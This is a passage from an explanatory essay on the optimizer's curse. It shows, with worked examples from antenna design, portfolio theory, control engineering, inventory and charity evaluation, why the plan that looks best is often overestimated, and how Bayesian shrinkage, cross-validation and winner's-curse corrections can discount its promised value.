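The same cancellation can ruin an engineering design. Ben-Tal and colleagues' 2002 paper gives the example of an antenna made of 40 concentric rings, where the optimization chooses how much to amplify each ring's signal. The antenna should respond with a strength between 0.9 and 1 to directions between 77 and 90 degrees above its plane, and as little as possible to directions below 70 degrees. In the optimal design, the unwanted response never exceeds 0.018. When Ben-Tal and colleagues simulated 100 antennas with random errors of up to 0.1 percent in the amplification, the largest unwanted response was between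 97 and 536. The sizes of the rings' contributions must add up to about 97,000 for such small errors to produce a response of 97, so the design relies on the contributions cancelling almost perfectly.

### Portfolios that swing on half a percentage point

A small error can also leave a plan feasible but change it drastically. In Harry Markowitz's 1952 portfolio model, an investor estimates each asset's expected return, its volatility (the standard deviation of the return) and its correlation with the other assets. A common objective is to maximize the portfolio's Sharpe ratio, which is its expected return minus the return on cash, divided by its volatility.

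Take two assets with equal volatility and a correlation of 0.95, each forecast to earn 8 percent more than cash. The best split is 50/50. If the forecast for the first asset rises to 8.5 percent, the best portfolio puts 109 percent of the money in the first asset and −9 percent in the second. (A negative holding is a short sale: the investor borrows the second asset and sells it to buy more of the first.) When volatilities are equal, the weight on each asset is proportional to its own forecast minus the correlation times the other forecast:

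first asset: 8.5 − 0.95 × 8 = 0.9

second asset: 8 − 0.95 × 8.5 = −0.075

Dividing both by their sum, 0.825, gives 1.09 and −0.09. With both forecasts at 8, each line would have come to 0.4. A half-point change is small compared with 8 but larger than 0.4, so this is another case of near-cancellation.

*1/N* (DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, 2006) gives a more extreme example. When two assets have a correlation of 0.99, raising the forecast return on one from 8 to 9 percent moves the optimal weights from 50 percent each to 635 and −535 percent. The portfolio's forecast return is 14.4 percent, but if both assets truly earn 8 percent, it earns 8. This is the optimizer's curse within a single plan, which holds the most of whichever asset the investor has overestimated.

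Michaud (1989) argued in *The Markowitz Optimization Enigma* that the method's major problem is its tendency to maximize the effects of input errors, and that without constraints it can do worse than splitting the money equally. He still thought it was better than many improvised methods, as long as investors adjusted the inputs carefully and set sensible constraints.

Large swings in the weights do not always hurt performance much. *Error Maximization*, a chapter of A Practitioner's Guide to Asset Allocation, acknowledges that small errors can badly misstate the weights when assets are similar, but argues that optimization is "reasonably robust to estimation error". The first example supports this. If both assets truly earn 8 percent, the 109/−9 portfolio has a Sharpe ratio only 1.7 percent below that of the even split, because it hardly matters which of two nearly identical assets the investor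 holds. The 23 percent loss in the second example is harder to dismiss.

*The Decision Geometry of Covariance Estimation for the Global Minimum-Variance Portfolio* (2026) proves that, for the portfolio with the lowest variance, the loss is exactly quadratic in the error in the weights. With two assets of equal volatility and correlation ρ, moving a fraction δ of the money away from the even split adds 2(1 − ρ)δ² times the variance of one asset. When the correlation is high, each misplaced dollar adds less variance, but the optimization misplaces many more dollars. The second effect is larger, so for small errors the extra variance grows roughly in proportion to the squared forecast error divided by 1 − ρ. Between the two examples, the forecast error doubles and 1 − ρ falls to a fifth, so the extra variance should be about twenty times as large, and it does rise from 3.6 percent to 69 percent.

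A ban on short sales limits the damage but not the instability. *Fragility of Minimum-Variance Portfolios* (Ovalle, Laird and colleagues, 2026) shows that with two assets, the lowest-variance portfolio is fragile when the correlation is close to the ratio of the volatilities and the two volatilities are nearly equal. In the paper's simulation, the assets have volatilities of 0.99 and 1 and a correlation of 0.99, and an investor re-estimates these values each day from the previous 63 trading days. The investor's daily purchases and sales averaged 14 percent of the portfolio. At a trading cost of half a percent, this would use up about 18 percent of the portfolio in a year, whereas holding only the more volatile asset would have raised volatility by just 1 percent.

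### Optimized portfolios against equal weights

If estimation errors matter this much, an investor who ignores all estimates and divides the money equally might do as well as one who optimizes. *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification* (DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, 2009) compared equal weights with 14 optimizing models on seven sets of real returns, judging each portfolio on returns that came after the data used to choose it. No model was consistently better than equal weights in Sharpe ratio, turnover or certainty-equivalent return (the riskless return that an investor would value as much as the portfolio). The paper also calculated that the basic Markowitz method would need about 3,000 months of data to beat equal weights with 25 assets and about 6,000 months with 50, while investors typically use 60 or 120.

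Yuan and Zhou (2023), in *Why Naive 1/N Diversification Is Not So Naive*, derive similar figures from theory. Let η be the number of assets divided by the number of months of data, and S the monthly Sharpe ratio of the truly best portfolio. For large portfolios, the estimated optimum achieves roughly this fraction of S:

√[(1 − η) / (1 + η/S²)]

Suppose the best portfolio has an annual Sharpe ratio of 0.5, close to that of the S&P 500, and equal weights achieve 85 percent of it. With 25 assets and 120 months of data, the optimized portfolio achieves only 27 percent of the best ratio, according to the formula. It needs about 3,200 months of data to overtake equal weights. If equal weights achieved only 50 percent of the best ratio instead of 85, it would need 433 months.

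*In Defense of Optimization* (Kritzman, Page and Turkington, 2010) blames the forecasts instead. It argues that studies favouring equal weights use the average return over a short recent period as the forecast for the next, which often produces implausible expectations. With simple forecasts from longer records, optimized portfolios usually beat equally weighted ones. Kritzman, Page and Turkington (2025) repeat the point, objecting in particular to forecasts that extrapolate five years of returns. DeMiguel and colleagues also found that errors in expected returns do much more harm than errors in correlations and volatilities. The two sides disagree about how easily an investor can get better forecasts.

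Michaud (2019), in a comment on an earlier paper by Kritzman, re-examined two of that paper's examples. One had eight national stock indexes with almost identical expected returns. With perfect inputs, the optimized portfolio would have had a Sharpe ratio of 0.37. With inputs estimated from 60 months of simulated returns, it averaged 0.30, while an equally weighted portfolio had 0.35. In the other example, with four very different assets, the two methods performed about equally well. Optimization therefore did worse against equal weighting when the assets were nearly interchangeable and it had little to gain. This pattern is plausible, though Michaud has a stake in the result because he heads an investment firm and recommends his own refined optimizer.

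Gelmini and Uberti (2024), in *The equally weighted portfolio still remains a challenging benchmark*, repeated the 2009 test with data up to 2023. Again, no strategy won on every dataset and measure, although more strategies beat equal weights on some of them. Results for the basic Markowitz method varied widely. On one set of 24 assets, its monthly Sharpe ratio was 0.42, against 0.19 for equal weights. On a set of industry portfolios, it was 0.06 against 0.22, though the best portfolio in hindsight would have reached 0.55.

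Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) show in *When and Why Naïve Diversification Works* that equal weights give the lowest variance if and only if each row of the covariance matrix (the table of variances and covariances) has the same sum. This means that every asset must contribute equally to the risk of an evenly split portfolio. They applied this result to combining 13 forecasts of American stock returns. For one-month forecasts, where noise dominates, the best mix was close to equal weights. At horizons of one and two years, versions of the optimized weights did better.

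### Controllers with no guaranteed margin

In control engineering, a controller reads sensors and continually adjusts a machine to keep it near a target. If the machine responds to the adjustments more strongly than the designer assumed, this input error may make the controller overcorrect, then overcorrect for that, and the deviations from the target may grow without limit. The gain margin is the factor by which the true response can differ from the assumed one before this happens.

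Before 1978, engineers knew that the linear-quadratic regulator, a type of optimal controller, has a guaranteed gain margin of 6 decibels, roughly a factor of two. But that controller needs exact knowledge of the machine's state. A linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) controller estimates the state from noisy sensors, then minimizes the expected cost of deviations and control effort. Doyle (1978) showed in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* that this type has no guaranteed margins.

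Doyle proved it with a small example. Let q be the penalty on deviations relative to control effort, σ the strength of the disturbances relative to sensor noise, and m the true response divided by the assumed one. The system can be stable only if

m < 1 + 1/(df), where d = 2 + √(4 + σ) and f = 2 + √(4 + q).

With q and σ both equal to 1, a response 5.6 percent stronger than assumed makes the system unstable. With both at 10,000, a response only 0.01 percent stronger is enough. Raising q and σ can make the margin arbitrarily small, even though each controller is optimal for its model.

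Many LQG controllers have comfortable stability margins, but Doyle showed that optimality doesn't guarantee them, so engineers have to test each design. In his example, the margin shrinks as the optimization puts more weight on performance by penalizing control effort less relative to deviations.

### When a large error hardly matters

Some optimal plans survive errors thousands of times larger. Consider a shop that sells D items a year, pays a fixed cost K for each delivery, and pays h a year to store an item. If it orders Q items at a time, it needs D/Q deliveries a year and holds Q/2 items on average, so its annual cost is

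KD/Q + hQ/2.

The cost is lowest at Q = √(2KD/h), the standard formula for the economic order quantity. With D = 800, K = 50 and h = 2, the shop should order 200 items at a time, at a cost of 400 a year. Suppose it wrongly expects to sell 1,600 and orders 283 at a time. Deliveries then cost 141 and storage 283, a total of 424, which is only 6 percent more than the minimum. In general, ordering k times the best quantity multiplies the cost by ½(k + 1/k). Because of the square root in the formula, doubling the demand forecast makes k only √2. Forecasting half the true demand raises the cost by the same 6 percent.

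Smaller errors add very little to the cost. A forecast that is 10 percent too high raises it by 0.11 percent, and one that is 20 percent too high raises it by 0.42 percent, nearly four times as much. A smooth cost curve has zero slope at its minimum, so a small deviation from the best plan raises the cost in proportion to the square of the deviation. For small input errors, the deviation is itself proportional to the error. A plan like this, with a smooth objective and no binding constraint, is called an interior optimum.

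*The Mathematics of Heuristic Portfolio Optimization (HPO)* (Noguer i Alonso, 2026) proves a similar result for simple investment rules, including equal weights. Each rule is exactly optimal only for a narrow set of expected returns, but if the true returns differ slightly from that set, the loss in efficiency is proportional to the square of the difference. The loss is therefore usually small, which helps explain why equal weights are so hard to beat. But the square is multiplied by a constant that can be large, as it was for the two assets with a correlation of 0.99.

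### What makes a plan fragile or forgiving

How much error a plan can tolerate depends on which input is wrong. The workshop's plan stays optimal while a unit of x earns between 20 and 40, and just below 20 the plan earns only slightly less than the best one. But a similarly small error in the machine hours for x makes the plan impossible to carry out. An overseer therefore learns more from finding out which inputs appear in a binding constraint than from asking how accurate the inputs are on average.

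For those inputs, the size of the uncertain terms relative to the remainder they must leave determines how large the violation will be. The same check works on an objective that is a small difference between large amounts. Large offsetting holdings, such as +635 and −535 percent, are a warning sign because the plan depends on the difference between two options that can barely be distinguished using the data. Capping each holding removes most of that exposure.

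The consequences also depend on whether anyone can correct the error after noticing it. If the workshop can rent machine time at 15 an hour, it pays 30 for the two missing hours and the plan still earns 1,770. Errors in the inventory formula's inputs do little damage partly because the shop can reorder whenever stock runs out, so the timing of orders adjusts to the true demand even though their size does not. If a ship delivers 200 items once a quarter and the shop can't order in between, demand that is 10 percent above the forecast leaves the shelves empty for about eight days every quarter. That is a minor loss of sales if the shop sells garden chairs, but a disaster if it sells insulin.

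## How much should the promised value be discounted?

The top-ranked plan's estimate is probably inflated. How much an overseer should subtract from it depends on how reliable the estimate is and on what comparable plans have delivered.

Even an unbiased estimate can need a discount. The statistician Stephen Senn attributes the opposite view to a confusion between two averages (Senn 2008). Unbiased estimates of a plan truly worth $15 million average $15 million, but plans estimated at $15 million are not necessarily worth that much on average, just as all Greeks are European but not all Europeans are Greek. If plans that good are rare, most of the high estimates will belong to worse plans that were overestimated, like the false positives in the disease example.

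### The shrinkage formula

Suppose a company receives a plan with an estimated value of $22 million. Comparable past plans (the reference class) delivered $10 million on average, with a standard deviation of $4 million. Errors in such estimates have a standard deviation of $3 million, and both true values and errors follow normal distributions.

Let m and τ be the mean and standard deviation of the reference class, V the estimate, σ the standard deviation of its error, and μ the unknown true value. The posterior probability of each possible μ is proportional to its prior probability times the probability of getting the estimate V if μ is right:

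exp(−(μ − m)²/2τ²) × exp(−(V − μ)²/2σ²).

This product is another normal curve, so its mean lies at its peak, where the two squared terms have the smallest sum. Setting the slope of that sum to zero gives (μ − m)/τ² = (V − μ)/σ². Solving for μ gives the discounted value:

m + k(V − m), where k = τ²/(τ² + σ²).

Here k is 16/25, or 0.64, so the company should expect 10 + 0.64 × 12 = $17.7 million. The posterior standard deviation is $2.4 million, which leaves only about a 4 percent chance that the plan delivers the full $22 million.

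Some rating websites use the same formula. In *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, describes how BeerAdvocate ranks beers. The site in effect gives every beer ten extra reviews at the site-wide average of 3.66 stars, so a beer with three five-star reviews scores 3.97 and one with a hundred scores 4.88. If single reviews have variance s², the average of n reviews has error variance s²/n, and k becomes n/(n + s²/τ²). Ten extra reviews are therefore correct if the variance of single reviews is ten times the variance of the beers' true quality. BeerAdvocate gave no such reason for choosing ten, and Karnofsky recalls that its rankings changed dramatically when it lowered the number.

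### When some estimates are rougher than others

A rival plan has an estimated value of $26 million, but the error in that estimate has a standard deviation of $8 million. Its k is therefore 16/80, or 0.2, and its discounted value is $13.2 million. This reverses the ranking, whereas taking 20 percent off every estimate would have kept the rival in first place. With k at 0.2, the rival would need an estimate above $48 million to regain first place.

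The same thing happens with longer lists. Suppose the company has ten plans with careful estimates (σ = 3) and ten with rough ones (σ = 8), all from the same reference class. On average, the top careful plan is estimated at $17.7 million and delivers $14.9 million, while the top rough plan is estimated at $23.8 million and delivers $12.8 million. Sorting by raw estimates usually puts a rough plan first, even though the top careful plan is worth about $2 million more on average.

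Often nobody tells the overseer which estimates are rough, but very high estimates are more likely to be. About one careful estimate in 1,500 exceeds $26 million, compared with one rough estimate in 27. If the two kinds are equally common, about 98 percent of estimates above $26 million are rough. Denrell and Liu made a similar argument about people in *Top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability* (2012). When luck affects some performances much more than others, the people with the very best results may be less able, on average, than those just below them.

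Karnofsky considers an extreme case in which actions have an average value of 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and someone estimates that an action is worth X, with an error whose standard deviation is also X. The discounted value is X/(X² + 1). An estimate of 1 is discounted to 0.5, 10 to about 0.1, and 100 to about 0.01. He uses this result against the argument that a large enough promised benefit justifies an action however weak the evidence. But the result depends on the error growing as fast as the estimate. If the error's standard deviation stayed at 1, an estimate of 100 would be discounted only to 50.

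### Why a longer search needs no extra discount

The statistician Philip Dawid argued in 1994 that in a Bayesian analysis the discount does not depend on how many options someone searched, even though expected disappointment grows with that number. The posterior already takes the data into account, so it is the same whether someone picked the option in advance or because of its result.

In the earlier case, true values and errors both have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so k is 0.5.

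| Options searched | Winner's average estimate | Winner's average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 |

The winner is worth half its estimate in every row. A longer search produces a higher estimate, but the formula subtracts more from a higher estimate, so the length of the search needs no separate correction. In the earlier example of product lines that all truly earn 1,800, τ and k are both zero, so the discounted value is 1,800 however long the list is.

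Senn (2008), in *A Note Concerning a Selection “Paradox” of Dawid’s*, tested the argument by simulation, with an error variance four times the variance of the true values. He compared 500 options drawn at random with 500 that each had the highest estimate in a group of ten. According to the formula, true value should rise by 0.2 for each one-unit increase in the estimate. It rose by 0.19 among the random options and 0.20 among the winners. Senn's later post, *Dawid’s Selection Paradox* (2013), explains that knowing the prior exactly is like having already seen thousands of options measured with great precision, so the rough estimates of the nine rejected options add nothing.

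The argument doesn't cover repeated estimates of a single plan. If an analyst values one plan ten times, with independent errors of $3 million, and reports only the highest estimate, it will be $4.6 million too high on average. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* gives the example of a company that tests one change to its recommender system several times and estimates the effect only from the tests that met the launch criteria. An overseer therefore needs to ask how many times analysts valued the chosen plan, and to see all the results.

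### If the prior is wrong

Dawid's argument also requires the right prior. Suppose the true values in the table have a standard deviation of 1, but the company assumes 2. It then uses a k of 0.8 instead of 0.5. It expects 1.74 from the winner of ten options and gets 1.09. With a hundred options, it expects 2.84 and gets 1.77. The remaining disappointment is 0.65 with ten options and 1.06 with a hundred, so the number of options matters again.

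*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) argues that assumed priors are generally wider than the true ones, because they reflect the analyst's ignorance, so the correction removes only part of the curse. *Bayesian Selective Inference* (2020) points out that a very wide prior gives almost the same result as taking the estimate at face value. An overseer who assumes a wide prior to seem neutral is in effect accepting the promised value. Dawid himself warned, in a remark published under Senn's post, that picking the best-looking result can make the answer much more sensitive to the prior.

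A mistaken average harms rough estimates most because they rely on it more heavily. If the company's reference class really averaged $8 million instead of $10 million, the careful plan's discounted value would fall by $0.7 million and the rough plan's by $1.6 million.

### Shared errors and related options

The formula uses only the winner's own estimate, but the other estimates can also be informative if the options' errors or true values are correlated. *Demystifying the bias from selective inference* (Lu and Deng, 2016) derives the exact correction for normal distributions. The simple formula is right if the errors are as strongly correlated across options as the true values are. Its discount is too large for the winner if the errors are more strongly correlated, and too small if the true values are.

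Suppose ten plans have independent true values, again with a standard deviation of 1. Their errors also have a standard deviation of 1, but half of the error variance is common to all ten, perhaps because every plan uses the same price forecast. The winner has an estimate of 2, which the simple formula reduces to 1. If the other nine estimates average 0, Lu and Deng's equations give 1.23, because those nine show no sign of a positive common error. If the other nine average 1, the forecast was probably too optimistic, and the equations give 0.77.

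Related true values have the opposite effect. Senn's example is a set of ten drugs from one chemical family, where half the variance in true effect is shared by the whole family. The drugs resemble each other, so if one stands out, its high estimate is more likely to be due to luck. With an error standard deviation of 2, the simple formula gives a true effect of 0.65 for a winner with an estimate of 3.25, but Lu and Deng calculate 0.40.

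Dawid's argument still holds in both cases if the analyst calculates the posterior from all ten estimates. An overseer who sees only the winning plan can't do that, which is a reason to ask for the rejected plans' estimates too.

### Blunders and rare successes

Extreme errors are very rare under a normal distribution, but a misplaced decimal point or a double-counted benefit can produce one. A distribution has heavy tails if extreme values are much more common than under a normal distribution. Suppose that 19 out of 20 estimates have the usual error standard deviation of $3 million, while one in 20 contains a blunder that raises the standard deviation to $20 million. The reference class is the same as before, and all values are in millions of dollars.

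| Estimate | Chance of a blunder | Discounted value, ignoring blunders | Discounted value, allowing for blunders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2% | 13.8 | 13.8 |
| 22 | 16% | 17.7 | 16.5 |
| 25 | 47% | 19.6 | 15.4 |
| 28 | 85% | 21.5 | 12.3 |
| 30 | 96% | 22.8 | 11.3 |

Allowing for blunders barely changes an ordinary estimate but removes most of the apparent advantage of an extreme one. Between about $22 million and $30 million, a higher estimate means we should expect a lower actual value. *When More Selection is Worse*, by Denrell, Liu and Le Mens, describes a similar paradox in a model where performance is skill plus noise. The average skill of those who survive selection may rise at first and then fall.

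When the true values have heavy tails, the discount needs the opposite correction, because a constant k discounts the few exceptional options too heavily. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, a paper by Meta researchers, reports simulations in which a constant k did worse than no discount at all when the tails were heavy enough. The paper's method replaces τ² with (V² + τ²)/4, where V is the estimate and the prior mean is zero, so the discount fades as the estimate grows. With τ and σ both equal to 1, an estimate of 1 becomes 0.33 and an estimate of 10 becomes 9.6, whereas the simple formula would give 0.5 and 5.

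Across 167 experiments that Meta had repeated on new samples, the simple formula cut the average gap between prediction and repeat result by 12 percent compared with the raw estimates, and the new method cut it by 21 percent. The repeat results also contain random error, so the true improvement is probably larger.

But this method would barely discount an estimate produced by a blunder. That is a reasonable risk in a randomized experiment, where the estimate averages hundreds of measurements and its error should be close to normal. When a plan rests on a handful of forecasts and a hand-built spreadsheet, an astonishing figure is more likely to be a mistake, and the overseer should discount it more heavily.

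### Where the prior comes from

A company with many past estimates can calculate the prior from them, a method called empirical Bayes. If errors are independent of true values, the variance of the estimates is the variance of the true values (τ²) plus the variance of the errors (σ²). So if past estimates have a variance of 25 and the errors have a variance of 9, the true values have a variance of 16. Kessler's correction of Amazon's results used this kind of calculation.

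With only a few past cases, m and τ are also uncertain. A hierarchical model gives them their own priors and updates these along with everything else. Smith and Winkler used such a model, as did Gelman and his colleagues for decision trees. In practice, the model pulls each estimate partly toward the average of the options under consideration, which also accounts for the similarity among related drugs in Senn's example.

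With either method, the analyst must still decide which cases are comparable. Karnofsky asks whether the prior for a charity that treats children for parasitic worms should be based on the average deworming charity, the average health charity, the average charity, or the average of all altruistic spending. A narrower class is more relevant but contains fewer cases, and nobody knows the average for most of these classes.

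Some governments publish standard corrections. The British Treasury first issued supplementary guidance on optimism bias in 2003, drawing on a review of 50 large public projects by the consultancy Mott MacDonald. The Treasury told officials to add up to 44 percent to the estimated capital cost of standard civil engineering projects and up to 66 percent for unusual ones, then reduce the addition as they dealt with the causes of past overruns.

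An uplift of this kind corrects the average estimate but does not pull extreme estimates toward the average. If two rival roads have estimated costs of £100 million and £150 million, adding 44 percent gives £144 million and £216 million. The first road still looks cheaper by the same proportion, even if its estimate is a wild guess. Past overruns also come from projects that somebody selected, so they already include the optimizer's curse. Officials who add the uplift and then correct separately for the curse would count it twice.

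### The dispute over arbitrary priors

Karnofsky criticized donors who rank charities by multiplying rough guesses together. He argued that such estimates always need a Bayesian adjustment, but that people can rarely make it with an explicit formula. He thought those who try usually adjust too little. Ranking by raw estimates also gives charities no reason to disclose their results, since a well-supported figure counts for no more than a guess. His own prior was largely intuitive, and he thought his intuition drew on far more experience than he could write down. Luke Muehlhauser was more confident, calling the solution "rather straightforward" in *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It*.

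In Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019), Christian Smith, who had led GiveWell's main cost-effectiveness analyses, disagrees with both. He accepts that the Bayesian correction may work very well for an organisation with plenty of data on the predicted and delivered value of its projects. But nobody has rigorously measured the impact of most charitable programs, and some causes are entirely new. He argues that a prior in such cases is often little more than an arbitrary number. When he tries to estimate the probability that a computer will emulate a whole human brain within his lifetime, he thinks of 1 in 10,000, then 1 in 100, and settles on 1 in 1,000.

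Christian Smith also objects to Karnofsky's use of intuition. He argues that anyone who really has a prior can draw it and calculate with it, even if they can't justify it. If Karnofsky thinks an explicit calculation would be unreasonable, then perhaps his intuitions are not a probability distribution at all, and he is recommending ordinary critical thinking. Smith offers no formula, but he suggests favouring options that look good under several different models. Mosquito nets, for example, are supported by randomized trials, national malaria trends and evidence on how nets work. He also suggests funding projects whose results arrive soon enough to test the predictions.

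Defenders of the correction reply that using raw estimates also involves choosing a prior. It amounts to assuming an infinitely wide one, which is usually a worse choice than a rough guess at the average. Counting how many models favour each option also tends to overrate the option with the highest count, because the count is a noisy score.

How much an arbitrary prior matters depends on what the overseer has to decide. Suppose the company's managers agree that the reference class averages $10 million but disagree about its standard deviation, with guesses from $2 million to $8 million. The discounted value of the careful plan then ranges from $13.7 million to $20.5 million, which is too wide for setting a budget. But the careful plan beats its rival for every guess in that range, and would still do so for any standard deviation up to $12.5 million, so the managers can choose between the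 plans without settling their disagreement. When plausible guesses differ by a factor of a hundred, as in the brain emulation example, the ranking may well change with the prior, and the overseer may need a way to choose without relying on a single set of probabilities.

As of 2026, GiveWell makes no explicit correction for the optimizer's curse. In reply to Christian Smith's criticism, it said its staff had looked for a suitable adjustment and found nothing promising. It relies instead on close scrutiny, outside reviews and research that could prove its recommendations wrong. It also discounts results it finds doubtful. The evidence that deworming raises later income comes almost entirely from follow-ups to one experiment, so GiveWell multiplies the estimated gain by 0.13. If comparable programs have no effect on average, that multiplier is equivalent to assuming that the experiment's error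 has a standard deviation 2.6 times that of the true effects. For its list of top charities, GiveWell requires strong evidence from randomized trials, which keeps the errors small.

This approach may still favour uncertain programs. If two programs receive the same scrutiny and one remains much less certain, comparing their estimates directly favours the less certain one, unless GiveWell has specifically discounted it. But adding a general correction to the existing discounts would penalize deworming twice for the possibility that luck affected the result of one experiment.

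## Can fresh data or a second model check the promise?

An overseer needs a prior to discount a plan's promise, and may not have one worth trusting. The overseer can instead check the promise against data. This works well if the data show what the plan itself would have achieved, but can fail badly if a model has to estimate that.

### Scoring a plan on the data that chose it

Suppose a shop has to set its weekly stock before it knows demand, and loses d² dollars if it misses demand by d items in either direction. Demand averages 100 items with a standard deviation of 20, so the best stock level is 100, which costs 20² = 400 dollars a week on average. The shop doesn't know these figures, so it uses its records of the last ten weeks and stocks their average demand, the level that would have cost the least over those weeks.

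Averaged over many such sets of ten weeks, the chosen level would have cost 360 a week on the records, but it costs 440 a week in later weeks. This is the optimizer's curse again, since the shop picked the level that scored best on the records. The best level, a stock of 100, would average 400 both on the records and in later weeks, so the chosen level appears to cost 40 less than the best one when it actually costs 40 more. Both differences equal the variance of demand divided by the number of weeks.

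The simplest repair is to score the plan on held-out data, which is data not used to build or choose it. The shop could set its stock from five weeks and score it on the other five. The score is unbiased, but a plan based on five weeks costs 480 instead of 440. Cross-validation wastes less data. Five-fold cross-validation leaves out two weeks at a time, sets the stock from the other eight, scores it on the two left out, and averages the five results. Leave-one-out cross-validation does the same with single weeks, which means computing ten plans.

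Iyengar, Lam and Wang (2023), in *Optimizer's Information Criterion*, calculate the bias instead of splitting the data. The idea is that each week pulls the plan toward itself and so improves its own score. If demand in one week was d items above the average, that week raised the shop's stock by d/10. This moved the stock closer to that week's demand and cut that week's cost by about 2d × d/10 = d²/5. Since d² averages 360 on the records, the average cut is 72, and adding it back gives 432. In general, with n observations, the correction to add is

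−(1/n) × average of (slope × influence).

The slope is how fast an observation's cost rises as the plan's setting increases, and the influence is n times the distance that the observation moved the setting. Here the slope is −2d and the influence is d.

| Method | Average reported weekly cost |
|---|---|
| Same ten weeks | 360 |
| Five weeks held out | 480 |
| Five-fold cross-validation | 450 |
| Leave-one-out cross-validation | 444 |
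| Optimizer's Information Criterion | 432 |
| True cost of the plan based on ten weeks | 440 |

With more data, leave-one-out and the criterion become nearly identical, but the criterion requires computing only one plan. In a test with 40 assets and 100 observations, Iyengar and colleagues used it to decide how cautious a portfolio should be. Choosing by the uncorrected scores led to no caution, while choosing by the corrected scores led to the level that was truly best. The method needs formulas for the slopes and curvature of the cost. A linear problem like the workshop's has no curvature, so the analyst must first replace its objective with a slightly curved one. The correction removes only the average bias, so a score based on ten weeks is still noisy.

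### Correcting the winner's estimate

Holding out data gives up more when the data come from an expensive trial. JOBSTART, a randomized trial in the 1980s, tested job training for American high-school dropouts at 13 sites. Twelve sites showed little effect on earnings, but in San Jose trainees earned over $6,500 more than the control group in the third and fourth years. The Department of Labor then had the San Jose program copied at 12 new sites, where trainees earned $1,135 less than the control group.

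In *Inference on Winners*, Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2023) asked whether the winner's curse could explain this. In their simulations of the trial, the winning site's estimate was too high well over 80 percent of the time, typically by almost $2,000. Using half the data to choose a site and the other half to measure its effect would remove the bias, but the chosen site would be worse by $514 on average, more than a quarter of the effect.

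Their own method uses all the data for both steps. A site wins only if its estimate exceeds the runner-up's, so when it wins, its estimate follows a normal distribution cut off below the runner-up's estimate. The method finds the true effect for which the observed estimate would be the median of this truncated distribution. The result is equally likely to be too high or too low, even counting only the cases where that site won, and it requires no prior.

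Suppose each estimate has a standard error of 1 and the winner scores 3. If the runner-up scores 2, the corrected estimate is 2.69. If the runner-up scores 2.9, it is −3.8. We would expect a poor option that got lucky to win narrowly, but the narrow margin reveals very little about how poor the option is, so the confidence interval becomes extremely wide. Andrews and colleagues therefore recommend a hybrid method for most purposes. It assumes that the true effect lies within a wide band around the estimate, but it guarantees accuracy only on average over the options that might win. With two options and a runner-up score of 2.9, it gives about 0.1 instead of −3.8.

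For San Jose, the correction was at most $3, because the site had won so clearly. Even a corrected forecast for the 12 copies included only positive effects, so selection alone can't explain why they failed. More likely the copies lacked something that San Jose had, such as its close ties to local employers. (The original standard errors are lost, so Andrews and colleagues had to reconstruct them, but the reconstructed errors would have to be 1.7 times as large to change this conclusion.)

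The correction mattered more in another application. Andrews and colleagues picked the neighbourhoods in 50 American urban areas where children from poor families appeared to do best as adults. In the uncorrected estimates, these children's adult incomes were 12.3 percentile points higher than those of children from neighbourhoods where families with housing vouchers typically lived. The hybrid method reduced the estimated gain to 10.3 points, which is still large.

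### Filling in missing outcomes with a model

All these methods need records of how the options performed. The shop's records of demand show what any stock level would have cost, and the trial measured the effect of training at every site. But many plans assign a treatment to each person, such as a drug to each patient, a discount to each customer, or a city to each refugee. The records show only what happened under the treatment each person received. If the plan would send a refugee to Denver but she went to Atlanta, no one knows whether she would have found work in Denver.

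Analysts often fill the gap with a model that predicts the outcome of every treatment for every person. They choose the plan with the best predicted outcomes and report the predicted improvement as its value. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) call this model-based evaluation in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*. To examine how common it is, they searched the journal *Management Science* from 2015 to 2024 for papers that estimated a model from data, used it to optimize a decision, and reported the improvement as a main result. A language model screened 875 titles and abstracts, and the researchers then read 111 papers in full and kept 55.

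Of the 55 papers, 53 judged their plan with a model, and 35 of those used the same model they had used to choose it. To justify this, 25 papers cited the model's accuracy, 19 the stability of its results and seven its calibration, meaning that predicted and actual outcomes agree on average among cases with similar predictions. Four trained a separate model on held-out data to evaluate the plan. Nine reported confidence intervals for the improvement, but none accounted for the optimization. The survey covers one journal and favours papers that report a gain in their abstracts, so it can't show how common the practice is elsewhere, and it doesn't show how many of the 53 gains were false.

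### A model that is right almost everywhere

Using a separate model and fresh data is not a sufficient safeguard. Bastani and colleagues show why with an example in which the treatment is a number t between 0 and 1, such as a dose. The benefit rises linearly from 0 at t = 0 to a peak at t = t₀, then falls linearly to 0 at t = 1. If the peak is 100 and t₀ is 0.99, the benefit falls from 100 to 0 over the last hundredth of the range.

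The historical data cover all doses evenly and at random, and there is so much of it that random error disappears. The analyst fits a straight line through the origin, βt, by least squares, which chooses the slope with the smallest average squared error:

β = (average of t × benefit) / (average of t²) = 33.17 / 0.3333 = 99.5.

For 99 percent of doses, the line is within 1.5 of the true benefit. But it rises over the whole range, so the recommended dose is the largest, t = 1, where the promised benefit is 99.5 and the true benefit is zero.

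The usual safeguards do not reveal the problem. The line accounts for 96 percent of the variance in benefits, and moving the peak closer to 1 can bring this figure arbitrarily close to 100 percent. A calibration check that sorts doses into ten equal bands would show a predicted average of 94.5 in the top band against an actual average of 90.9, a gap few analysts would find alarming. The doses were random, so the data contain no hidden difference between people who received high and low doses. If the analyst splits the data and fits a second line to the other half, that line is identical to the first and also predicts 99.5.

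In general, model-based evaluation overstates a plan's value by the evaluating model's average error on the treatments in the plan. Fitting the second model to fresh data makes its random errors independent of the plan, so they average out to zero. But both models share the errors that come from misspecification, and the optimization has already selected treatments where those errors most inflate the predicted value. The real outcomes of a few people who received the recommended dose would expose the error.

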